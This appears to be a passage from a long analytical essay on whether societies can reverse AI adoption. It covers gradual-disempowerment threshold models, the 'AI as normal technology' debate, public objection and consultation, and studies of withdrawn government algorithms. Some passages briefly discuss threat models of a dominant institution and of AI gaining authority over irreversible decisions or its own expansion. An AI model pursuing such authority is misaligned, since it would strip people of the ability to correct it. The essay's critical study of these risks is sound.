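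None of that is irreversible by itself, since voters could tax the owners of the machines or forbid certain uses. It could become permanent because people usually correct one failing system by using the others. They use the state to restrain companies, and money and public opinion to influence the state. If they were losing influence in all three areas at once, they might no longer be able to impose a remedy by the time they agreed on one.

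Kulveit and colleagues rely on reasoning and historical comparison, and I would not call their argument a proof of permanence even if every premise held. It gives good reasons to expect weaker incentives, but it does not establish that people who still have votes, property and courts would watch this happen for several decades without using them. It is harder to dismiss than the argument about a dominant institution because each step could look sensible to the person taking it, as it does to the manager in the invented city who saves money by laying off the staff who know the spreadsheet.

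### Two models of a threshold

Two papers from 2026 try to find the point past which people could not rebuild a lost ability. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls it a "reversibility threshold". Sahoo argues that governments spend their money and attention on visible crises, so experts in slower problems leave or get reassigned. Officials then hand more decisions to AI, which erodes their expertise further. Past the threshold, rebuilding that expertise would cost so much more than using more AI that no rational institution would pay for it.

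In Sahoo's equation, each year's human capacity is last year's multiplied by

1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 (if the capacity goes unused)

where D is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI. If they delegate everything, capacity shrinks by 17 per cent a year, and after 18 years only 3.5 per cent is left. Sahoo estimates that the threshold comes after 15 to 20 years in the baseline case and 8 to 50 years across the other settings.

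This equation does not allow capacity to rise. If officials stopped delegating and put every expert back to work, the multiplier would be exactly 1, and capacity would stay at 3.5 per cent forever. Sahoo has therefore assumed that the loss is permanent rather than derived it. One of the paper's charts shows capacity recovering after a full set of reforms, which is impossible under the published equation.

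Sahoo's check against American budget data is no better. It puts federal spending on prevention in 2007 at 150 billion dollars and at about 86 per cent of all federal spending. Those figures imply a total budget of about 174 billion dollars, but it was actually more than 2.5 trillion.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do include relearning. They measure human capability H on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is again the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Capability changes at the rate

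α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part describes learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do, and they learn slowly when they have little skill to build on. The constant α sets the speed of learning, and ε, which is 0.01 in the main version, lets people relearn from almost no skill. The second part describes forgetting, at a speed set by β. In another equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too.

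Park and colleagues simulated 100 people and varied the AI's capability, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Human capability stayed above 0.8 while the AI's was below 0.8, but fell to 0.594 when the AI's reached 0.85 and to 0.162 when it reached 0.9. The researchers put the threshold for this decline at about 0.85 and say that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

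The paper's equation does not support this. When people stop delegating altogether, learning starts very slowly, but each gain makes the next one faster. Solving the equation with ε at 0.01 shows that recovery from zero to one half takes about 4.6/α. With ε at 0.25, it takes about 1.4/α, so making ε 25 times larger makes recovery only about three times as fast. The paper's sensitivity test found a similar ratio, 2.8.

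Park and colleagues also fitted the equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, which gave an α of 0.013 and a β of 0.004. If these are yearly rates, ten years of complete delegation would lower capability from their starting average of 0.64 to about 0.61, and people would regain the loss in about eight years. Recovery would take centuries only after far longer delegation. Capability would take roughly a thousand years of complete delegation to fall to 0.01, and then about 300 years to climb back to 0.5. Some skills fade much faster than school mathematics, but Park and colleagues have no measurements of how quickly people relearn them.

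In this model, people can still relearn, but they stay dependent because they keep choosing an AI that is better than they are. This is a serious problem of motive and authority, but a rule could address it. In the simulations, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305.

The model draws on real studies, such as one in which students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on an exam taken without it. These studies measured decline, but none followed people for long enough after the AI was gone to test whether a point of no return exists. Park and colleagues call this threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

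Other papers disagree about how hard relearning is. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that an organisation may still lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in human judgement after it removes an AI system. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes lost skill as straightforward to remedy in principle by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. Both can be right, because a doctor who is out of practice can relearn alongside colleagues who are not, while an office whose experts have all retired has nobody to ask. Even that office could hire from another city, so the loss would be permanent only if the skill disappeared nearly everywhere, along with the means of teaching it.

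### The normal-technology reply

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think there will be time to correct mistakes. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. A new AI method has no such effects until someone builds a product with it, people adopt the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each stage takes time, and working habits change slowly even when a company releases software worldwide overnight.

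Much of their evidence is historical. Electric power did little to raise factory productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. These data show how fast people adopt technology, but the claim that slow adoption leaves enough time for correction rests on reasoning.

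Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives individuals, companies and governments many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many limits on a system's power lie outside it. This directly challenges the idea of a dominant institution, because somebody still has to give a better program an army or a budget.

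Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, take the opposite view of speed. They argue that AI has removed much of the friction between having a capability and using it, so small risks can add up quickly. If each automated action has probability p of causing an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a one in a million risk and a million actions, that chance is 63 per cent. The formula is correct, but the paper gives no estimate of p for any real system, and its main theorem is little more than the statement that people keep control if AI never gets authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources or its own expansion.

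A better objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow change can be irreversible too. Electricity spread slowly, yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it as an example of something nobody could now remove. To illustrate slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor mention in the guide that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. The example illustrates slow abandonment equally well, so an institution that takes twenty years to accept a new system may take just as long to get rid of it.

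Gradual disempowerment doesn't require fast change either. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but still expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Slow adoption doesn't rule that out, but it does give people more opportunities to notice a mistake and more years in which they still remember the old way of working. Both are worth a lot in the two-period example.

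The disagreement continued in 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. He accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and abilities that even developers do not foresee, and was open to the government stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that their argument about slow adoption was never meant to cover misuse, where an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures.

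Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience to deal with misuse, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, the successful response was to patch software faster and pay people to report flaws, while leaving the internet open. They expect restrictions on powerful models to gain only a few months before similar models are widely available. They admit that the change could be painful for schools, hospitals and small public agencies with weak defences.

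Resilience is a way to live with a technology that people can't take back. It helps them stop attacks and repair the damage, and it may be the best available answer once copies of a model have spread widely. It doesn't help much with the slower problem of office staff forgetting how to work without their software.

### What would count as evidence

Reversing an error refutes the claim that it was permanent, but failing to reverse it doesn't prove the claim, because a later attempt might succeed. Evidence for permanence will therefore always be indirect, but several things would make such a claim more or less believable.

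The threshold models are the easiest to test. Researchers could randomly assign offices or clinics to use AI for different lengths of time, then take it away and follow the staff for a year or two. If people regained their skills at a steady rate however much they had lost, there would be little reason to believe in a threshold. If recovery stalled among those who had delegated most, even with training and time to practise, the threshold models would deserve much more attention than they do now.

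Records of real systems can test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that slow adoption leaves time to correct errors. The claim gains support if public bodies keep withdrawing ten-year-old faulty systems about as quickly as new ones. It loses support if older systems take increasingly longer to withdraw once a fault is proven, or if offices keep a system they have found harmful because nobody can do the work without it. The guide's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events is less useful here, because it concerns what AI can do, not whether people can stop using it.

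To track gradual disempowerment, Sahoo suggests counting how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations. But that number could also fall because the system is making fewer mistakes. A more informative test would be to insert known errors into the recommendations and measure how many of them officials catch, and whether anyone acts on what they find. Researchers could also check whether governments that depend less on taxes from work become less responsive to voters.

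The idea of a dominant institution is the hardest to test while there is still time to act. The gap between the leading developers and everyone else is probably the best early sign. As long as rivals can match the most capable systems within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan say they can, no institution is close to the uncontested power that permanent lock-in would require. The argument would deserve much more weight if a government or company that also controlled the means of force kept extending its lead for years.

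## Why users and public interest groups might help or hinder correction

In the two-period example, the ability to stop a bad system was worth €27,000 only because the city found out after a year that the system was bad. The supplier has little reason to look hard for faults, and the managers who bought the system may prefer not to hear about them. The caseworkers who use the system, the claimants it makes decisions about, and the groups that act for them could also report faults. They often know things that the managers don't, but they can also raise false alarms or defend a system that the city ought to drop.

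### What outsiders can see

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) discusses simulations in which language models stand in for a population. It argues that people from that population might notice errors that technical reviewers miss, because they know how people around them behave. A programmer at the benefits office might assume that everyone who starts a job is paid at the end of the month, but a claimant whose employer pays six weeks late would spot the mistake at once.

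This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and some faults show up only across many cases. For example, a fraud program might flag 12 per cent of households in one district and 6 per cent in another, but each family would know only whether the program had flagged its own claim.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers can easily count departures but have to guess the reasons. A complaint supplies the reason, but making one takes time and effort. Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though customers could switch to trucks. The customers most likely to complain had already switched, and the railway could rely on public money, so losing their fares had little effect on it.

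The benefits office is in much the same position. When 200 applicants withdrew their claims, the office saved money, so nobody in the finance department had a reason to ask why. The claimants who stayed could not go to a competitor, so they had only voice. Exit works better against a company that sells a chatbot and loses money when subscribers leave. But it does nothing for a job applicant ranked last by an employer's software, because the employer is the customer and may be happy with the ranking.

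The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued more generally for having many critics, because no planner can foresee every consequence of a policy, but people who each look after their own interests will together notice most of the important ones. The arithmetic supports this if the critics work independently. If each of three groups has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a bad system, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If all three rely on the same report from the supplier, that chance may be no higher than 50 per cent.

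What critics know also depends on when they speak. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson the idea that people need ways to dissent before, during and after a decision, and applies it to the design, training and deployment of AI systems. Collingridge's dilemma applies to objections too, since a tenants' group has payment letters to show only after the launch, when the system is harder to change.

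### The cost of objecting

Noticing a fault does little to correct it if nobody will pay to challenge it. Suppose a court challenge to the benefits calculator costs 15,000 euros. No household will spend that much to recover 720 euros. The 3,000 underpaid households could cover the cost by paying 5 euros each, and together they would recover 2.16 million euros. But a household gets the corrected payment whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

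The economist Mancur Olson described this collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Large groups often fail to act even when every member would gain, but small groups tend to organise when each member has a lot at stake. The calculator's supplier is in effect a group of one, so it will pay for its own lawyers.

A standing organisation such as a union avoids part of the problem because it already has money. Members pay dues partly for things only they get, such as legal advice, and the union can spend some of that income on a case that helps everyone. It can also protect a caseworker who reports a fault. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how institutions use and revise AI, observes that people who depend on an employer are less willing to report problems. Even a company's own AI ethics staff may recognise a risk but have no power to decide, and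 may suffer personally for raising it.

In participatory design, the people who will use a technology help to design it. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, think early participatory design worked because of unions. They cite UTOPIA, a Scandinavian project that produced a legal agreement backed by trade union authority, so the workers' influence did not depend on the goodwill of the organisation they were trying to influence.

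These groups still have to choose their cases. A legal aid office with money for two cases a year will sensibly pick faults that hurt thousands of people, so there may never be a group to take up a fault that hurts twelve.

### When outsiders get in the way

People who rely on a system may defend it, as some ChatGPT users did when OpenAI retired a model they had grown attached to. Caseworkers may like a calculator that saves them an hour a day even if it underpays claimants. Claimants may also want to keep an error that benefits them. If the calculator had overpaid 3,000 households, many would have opposed a correction, especially if the office planned to reclaim the money.

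An organised campaign may also use the names of people who never agreed to it. In June 2025 an air quality regulator in southern California received more than 20,000 comments opposing two clean-air rules. According to a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a consultant with ties to the gas industry organised the campaign, and the comments came through an AI-powered platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, most of those who answered said they had not submitted anything.

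The regulator's board rejected the rules. The article attributes the rejection to the comments, but that is hard to establish, and a small sample is not enough to determine how many of the 20,000 were false. Still, if an official counted them as 20,000 independent objections, the actual number may have been closer to one.

Sincere objections can be mistaken, and people may disagree about which ones are. Dobbe and colleagues discuss a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photos of members of Congress with public arrest photos. The software wrongly matched some of the members, and 40 per cent of those were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that Rekognition was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that there were many false matches because the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than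 Amazon recommended for such a serious task.

Dobbe and colleagues argue that Amazon and the ACLU meant different things by safety. Amazon was defending the product as designed for its customers, while the ACLU wanted to protect people who had never agreed to its terms. Amazon's reply is strong on whether Rekognition works at the recommended setting. But if nothing stops a police department from choosing the lower setting, the ACLU had found a real danger in selling the software to the police.

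### Detections and false alarms

Suppose the invented city stops a system whenever outsiders object to it after the first year. Let d be the probability that they object to a bad system, and f the probability that they object to a good one.

Stopping a bad system costs 10 but prevents 100 of harm in the second year, a gain of 90. There is a 30 per cent chance that the system is bad, so detection is worth 0.3 × 90 × d, or 27d. Stopping a good system also costs 10, and the city loses the 50 it would have gained in the second year, so the total loss is 60. There is a 70 per cent chance that the system is good, so false alarms cost 0.7 × 60 × f, or 42f. Reversibility is therefore worth

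27d − 42f

If outsiders object to 80 per cent of bad systems and 10 per cent of good ones, this comes to 21.6 − 4.2 = 17.4. If they object to 50 per cent of bad systems and 35 per cent of good ones, it comes to 13.5 − 14.7 = −1.2. In the second case, the city would be slightly better off with a system that nobody could stop, because 62 per cent of the systems the city shut down would be good.

False alarms matter so much here because most systems are good. If only half were good, the formula would be 45d − 30f, and the same unreliable critics would be worth 12. A city that often buys bad software should therefore be quicker to act on complaints.

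The formula also complicates Lindblom's argument. Suppose again that each of three independent groups has an even chance of noticing a bad system, and that the city stops a system if any group objects. If each group also objects to 10 per cent of good systems, having three groups instead of one raises the value of reversibility from 9.3 to 12.2. If each objects to 20 per cent of good systems, having three groups lowers the value from 5.1 to 3.1, because three groups also raise more false alarms than one.

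A city would do better to investigate an objection before giving in to it. Suppose an inquiry costs 5 and reliably tells good systems from bad ones. In the case that came to −1.2, outsiders would object 39.5 per cent of the time, so inquiries would cost about 2 on average. The city would keep all 13.5 from detection and end up with about 11.5. Even fairly unreliable critics are therefore worth listening to, as long as someone competent and honest checks what they say.

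These sums weigh everyone's gains and losses equally. If a good system mostly saves the office money and a bad one mostly hurts claimants, the office and the claimants will disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable.

### Consultation that changes nothing

An agency can also invite objections and ignore them. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder by how much power they give people. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI and places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the ladder's "tokenistic middle" when people have no enforceable right to influence the result. Most participatory AI projects seem to belong there. In a review of 80 such initiatives, cited in *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the vast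 majority consulted people on narrow details without giving them real power to decide.

Pandey and Saxena try to explain why this persists even where officials mean well. An agency has to prove that it consulted people, so it collects things it can file, such as attendance counts, coded feedback and compliance reports. A request for a clearer letter fits into a feedback category, but a demand that the agency not use the system at all may not fit into any, and so may drop out of the record. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap. They expect that legal duties to consult would not remove it, because agencies would have to document compliance in the same way.

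They closely read 22 documents about a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, and rules on surveillance technology in Oakland. They say the Detroit process was fully documented but had no effect. Oakland partly escaped the trap. Its ordinance was one of the strongest of its kind in the United States, but its own organisers saw the exception for "exigent circumstances" as a way round it.

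Official documents are better evidence of how agencies write about participation than of why officials kept a system. A manager may have taken an objection seriously and rejected it for good reasons. Pandey and Saxena also chose the three cases to illustrate different forms of the trap. They hold that Oakland's partial success does not count against their theory, but it is hard to tell what evidence would.

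Sahoo goes further and argues that a formal channel for objections can be worse than none, an effect the 2026 paper calls "legitimacy laundering". The argument has four premises:

- People can see their objections in a public register, where auditors appear to review them.
- This makes people trust the institution more.
- They fail to notice that almost no objections succeed and that the auditors are themselves AI systems.
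- The institution uses the extra trust to hand over more decisions to AI than it otherwise could.

People may well trust an agency more when it publishes their complaints. But it is less likely that they would go years without noticing that nearly every complaint fails, at least if a union or legal aid office keeps count. An agency could make this easy to check by publishing the share of complaints that led to a change.

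The argument depends mostly on its last premise. If the institution would have handed over the same decisions anyway, the register is useless but does no extra damage. Sahoo gives no evidence on this. If the register worked as Sahoo describes, the point of no return should come sooner, but in the paper's simulation a register of objections delays it from about 18 years to about 25 (the paper's text says 25 to 35). The simulation rests on assumed numbers, so it doesn't refute the idea, but it doesn't support it either.

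Sahoo's point about upkeep is better. Somebody has to maintain the register and understand the system well enough to audit it, and people need enough standing to challenge the system. People who can do these things become scarcer as an office relies on AI for more of its work.

AI can also filter what officials hear from the public when an agency uses it to summarise thousands of consultation responses. A summary that omitted a minority objection would still look like a record of consultation. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) proposes auditing how such consultations represent the people who took part.

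*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) counts participation only when someone can link its documented influence to a change in an AI system or its governance. This test would expose a consultation that changed nothing. But an agency could pass it by rewording a letter, or fail it after rejecting a bad objection for good reasons. If Pandey and Saxena are right, the test would also favour whatever is easy to record.

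Other writers emphasize power more than records. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that companies cannot align their use of AI with the public interest unless the public can contest that use. Maas and Moreno Inglés, in *Beyond Participatory AI*, want legal, economic and political arrangements that redistribute power to the people AI affects. An enforceable right to an answer would at least make it harder for an office to ignore a complaint.

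### From evidence to a decision

Tran distinguishes the power to correct a system from the practical means of doing without the system. Tran calls this power "authoritative corrigibility", a term that here describes institutions, not AI agents, and means the ability to connect a well-supported challenge to a decision that can change practice. People need a way to put evidence on record and reach the responsible authority. That authority must give reasons that others can review and be able to carry out its decision.

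An advisory panel does not meet this standard if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. An office that examines a complaint and decides to keep the system can still meet the standard, as long as it documents its reasons and safeguards and can revisit the decision.

Tran calls the practical means "retained option value", an institution's remaining ability to change course after it has committed itself. Economists express option value as a number, such as the 27 in the example, but Tran uses the term qualitatively. The remaining options might include changing supplier, returning to a simpler process, or ending the application while keeping the service running. An option is feasible only if the institution has the time and resources for it.

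Tran imagines two hospitals. In the first, an oversight committee can suspend a system, but the staff have no safe way to run the service without it. The second could easily switch to a different system, but nobody there has a duty to consider complaints. Both hospitals may keep a faulty system, and adding a complaints form would not help either of them.

In the city's example, the value depends heavily on these capacities. It is 17.4 if officials act on every objection, but 4.35 if they act on only one in four, regardless of merit. If they act on every objection but have no good fallback, stopping costs 60 instead of 10, the formula becomes 12d − 77f, and the value falls to 1.9.

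Tran sets a high standard of evidence for both capacities. To show authoritative corrigibility, a researcher would trace a particular concern to an identified decision-maker's response and, if the concern was justified, to a change in the system's use, the contract or working practice. An audit office is only a possible route to correction until its records show that it works.

Evidence of retained option value would include a tested move to another system, a funded plan for keeping the service running, and staff who still have the necessary skills. A list of other suppliers or a contractual right to leave is weaker evidence. A cancelled project doesn't prove that an institution learned anything, because managers may have cancelled it after a price rise or a budget cut.

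Such evidence is scarce. Tran compared the United States, China and France using 72 references and national indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The indicators cover areas such as research spending, skills and internet access, but leave correction and feasible exit "largely unmeasured". The references also lacked comparable records that followed a complaint through to a correction.

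Tran selected the references purposefully and did not keep a complete record of the search, so may have missed better evidence. Tran also cautions that missing evidence does not show that an institution lacks a capacity. To find out whether it has one, researchers need the records of particular systems.

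## Comparative studies of withdrawn systems

Researchers have begun to collect records of withdrawn systems. These collections help explain how withdrawals happen and what delays them. They are much weaker evidence on whether users and public interest groups make withdrawal more likely, because the researchers found most of their cases through public controversies.

### Sixty-one government systems

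In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Between February and September 2020, they asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports and official websites. They wrote detailed case studies of 12 systems, four each in policing, child welfare and fraud detection, using documents and 23 interviews.

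Governments stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that came before any known use, though some police forces in those places may have tried the technology anyway. A ban can spare a city a difficult withdrawal but doesn't test whether the city could carry one out, so only the 31 systems stopped after being put into use are evidence about reversibility.

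The researchers also recorded what had influenced each decision.

| Factor | Number of the 61 systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |

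Political intervention, procurement trouble, company decisions and other reasons account for another 22 factors. The total is 147 factors for 61 systems, or about 2.4 each, so most decisions had more than one recorded cause. The counts also don't show who first raised a concern. An official who doubted that a system worked may have got the idea from a newspaper, or from a caseworker whose complaint was never made public.

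Nine of the 19 cases classed as "legal action" were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten were legal challenges, of which eight succeeded, one was still pending and one ended when the government dropped the system before the hearing.

The detailed cases show more clearly how outside criticism reached somebody with authority. In Los Angeles, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group, researched PredPol and LASER, two programs that the police used to predict crime. The group pressed the police department's inspector general to review them, and the review found a range of problems. The police suspended LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, officials themselves invited an outside review of a similar program, PRECOBS. After a four-year trial, they decided not to adopt it.

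Redden and colleagues are careful about saying what caused a system to be withdrawn. A court order to stop a system leaves little doubt about why it ended, but they found it much harder to tell whether a critical article had changed an official's mind. In some of the 12 detailed cases, they had trouble finding anyone willing to be interviewed.

### Forty campaigns in six phases

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) searched research articles and three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts, and chose 40 cases in which people had called for an organisation to abandon an algorithm because of its harm. By the time they wrote, 24 had ended in withdrawal. That figure is generous, because they treated a product sold to many customers as one system and counted it as withdrawn if a single customer had dropped it.

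They built a timeline for each case and sorted the events into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Campaigns can repeat or skip phases.

In the discovery phase, outsiders learn that a system exists or that it causes harm. They then try to diagnose the problem, either by testing the system's outputs or by finding out who made the decisions behind it. Missouri made this unusually easy by publishing a proposed formula for allocating home care before using it. Legal aid organisations and researchers worked with home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, and outside researchers found that the formula would severely cut care for a large group of residents.

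Dissemination means getting the findings to a wider audience. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool for screening child welfare reports when the Associated Press published a critical story about such tools. Two weeks later, the department decided to stop using the tool. In the dialogue phase, system owners answer their critics, sometimes with outright denial. A vice-president of the US National Eating Disorders Association accused an activist of lying about harmful advice from Tessa, the association's chatbot, and then retracted the accusation.

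The owner or a higher authority then decides whether to repair the system, leave it alone or withdraw it. Most withdrawals in the sample were the owner's choice. "Death" covers the period afterwards, when the organisation moves to another way of working and people seek redress for harm the system caused.

Three of the timelines show how much the pace varied.

| | Tessa (United States) | Predictive policing pilot (Pittsburgh) | Takaful cash aid (Jordan) |
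|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | February 2022 | February 2017 | May 2019 |
| Who raised the alarm | An activist who tried the chatbot, May 2023 | Students, after a research paper revealed the pilot in October 2018 | Human Rights Watch, which began interviewing residents in October 2021 |
| Who could stop it | The association | The city | The national aid agency |
| Result | Shut down two days after the activist's post | The city said by June 2020 that the pilot had ended, and banned the practice that September | Still in use when the study appeared |

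Withdrawing Tessa took only two days, but the chatbot had been running for 15 months by then. In Pittsburgh, the public didn't learn about the pilot for 20 months, and the city took about another 20 to say it was over. Jordan's agency repaired its system after people complained that the payments were arbitrary. It stopped using the algorithm to set the amount of aid but kept using it to decide who got any.

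### What made withdrawal faster or slower

Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that seemed to influence whether an organisation withdrew a system and how quickly:

- whether the people it affects are consumers who use it or subjects who may not know about it
- what the owner hopes to gain from it
- how many other systems and procedures depend on it
- whether the owner tells the public about it, and when
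- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
- whether regulators and lawmakers are willing to act

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people. The Korean chatbot Lee-Luda was withdrawn 20 days after its launch, and Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model, within three days. People who talk to a chatbot know it exists, can show others what it wrote, and can stop using it. Someone whose benefit claim goes through a scoring program may have none of these advantages.

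Not every company with unhappy consumers gives way so easily. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports. In 45 per cent of them, the developer also ran the system, so it was clear whom to hold responsible. Yet these cases, which included 41 crashes involving Tesla cars, made up only 33 per cent of the incidents for which the database recorded a response. The figures don't refute the pattern, because the database's editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and a response is not a withdrawal. But they do suggest that a free chatbot is a poor guide to what happens when users object to a product a company depends on.

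Systems were harder to withdraw when other processes depended on them, as the theory of path dependence would predict. A standalone chatbot was much easier to drop than an algorithm inside an official procedure, because dropping the algorithm meant changing everything that relied on it. Johnson and colleagues call this a domino effect. For example, after courts ruled against formulas for allocating care, officials had to hurriedly set up a new process and train people to make the assessments. Johnson and colleagues advise system owners to limit dependencies and budget for a fallback in advance.

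Contracts can also make automated systems harder to withdraw. Redden and colleagues describe how Indiana automated its welfare administration through a private company, and thousands of people lost food stamps, medical cover and other benefits. The company still expected the state to honour the contract, and the two fought a long and expensive court battle.

Withdrawals that a court or regulator imposed also took much longer than voluntary ones, often several years. This does not mean that suing slows withdrawal, because owners who give in after a newspaper article never reach court, and the court cases are mostly those in which the owner had refused to stop. Johnson and colleagues suggest that lawmakers can act faster by passing a clear ban than critics can by testing old laws in court. The city bans in the other study, however, followed years of campaigning, so a ban is quick only if the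 time is measured from when the council takes up the proposal.

Several of the seven factors also tend to occur together. A public chatbot, for example, is a standalone consumer product that anyone can test, and screenshots of it spread easily. The study's forty cases are too few to separate these advantages and show which matters most.

The paper's wording sometimes makes the findings sound more statistical than they are. It describes viral cases as "significantly more likely" to lead the owner to act, but neither the main text nor the appendices contain a statistical test. The researchers used thematic analysis: they read the material closely, labelled events and looked for patterns. This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of things happen, but it can't establish how much more likely one outcome is than another.

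A test on this sample would probably have been inconclusive anyway. Suppose 20 of the 40 campaigns had gone viral, and 15 of those (75 per cent) had ended in withdrawal, compared with 9 of the other 20 (45 per cent). Even if going viral made no difference, a gap at least that wide in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten.

### After the system is off

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who withdrew a deployed system did not review the decisions it had already influenced. As far as they could tell, nobody rescreened the applicants whom Amazon's experimental recruiting tool had marked down, and Oregon did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. The few exceptions included the British exam boards, which replaced every grade an algorithm had set. Most owners also paid no compensation, and none in the sample made amends for psychological or other non-material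 harm.

The Amazon case also shows how little outsiders can learn about this stage. *The Fall of an Algorithm* relied on public sources, and *AI Debris* notes that Amazon never published a review of what went wrong. Reporters established that the tool penalised CVs containing the word "women's" and that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Nobody outside the company knows whether those recommendations changed how recruiters judged candidates afterwards.

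Some products reappeared elsewhere. Los Angeles and Palo Alto dropped PredPol, but public records showed that the company had contracts with dozens of American cities, many previously undisclosed. The company later renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with one about community policing. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintained versions of the prediction software at the time of the study.

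PredPol is a weak example of a withdrawn system because other cities still had the software after Los Angeles stopped using it. Residents of Los Angeles might well regard the campaign as a success, while residents elsewhere may not have known that their city had the same software. A customer can end its own use of a product, but the supplier keeps the code and has an incentive to find another buyer. The supplier may not even share the cost of the failure. In Arkansas, for instance, the state paid the whole settlement over its care algorithm.

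Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, handled such cases more strictly. They searched a different incident database, the AIAAIC Repository, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Using keywords for responses such as "suspension" or "withdrawal", they found 143 cases. They discarded 52, some because the case was not really about an AI system and others because the owner had only changed the system or later brought it back. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest.

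That left 91 withdrawals between 2016 and 2025, 77 of them after deployment. They make up 4.3 per cent of the database, but this isn't a withdrawal rate, because the entries are incidents rather than systems and one product can appear many times, as Tesla does in the other database. Some incidents, such as anonymous deepfake scams, have no known owner who could withdraw the system. The search would also have missed any withdrawal that nobody had recorded as a response.

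### Whether critics made the difference

Civil society groups had criticised 26 of the 61 cancelled government systems, or 43 per cent. These figures cannot show whether criticism gets systems cancelled. That would require comparing how often governments cancel criticised and uncriticised systems, and nobody counted the systems that governments kept.

The published figures do not show whether governments cancelled criticised systems more often than others. If the governments ran 1,000 systems, including the 61 they cancelled, three different cases would fit the figures equally well. If groups had criticised 100 systems, governments would have cancelled 26 per cent of those (26 of 100) and 3.9 per cent of the rest (35 of 900), and criticism would appear to make cancellation much more likely. If groups had criticised 426, both rates would be 6.1 per cent and criticism would appear to make no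 difference. If they had criticised 700, the rates would be 3.7 per cent for criticised systems and 11.7 per cent for the rest, and criticism would appear to make cancellation less likely.

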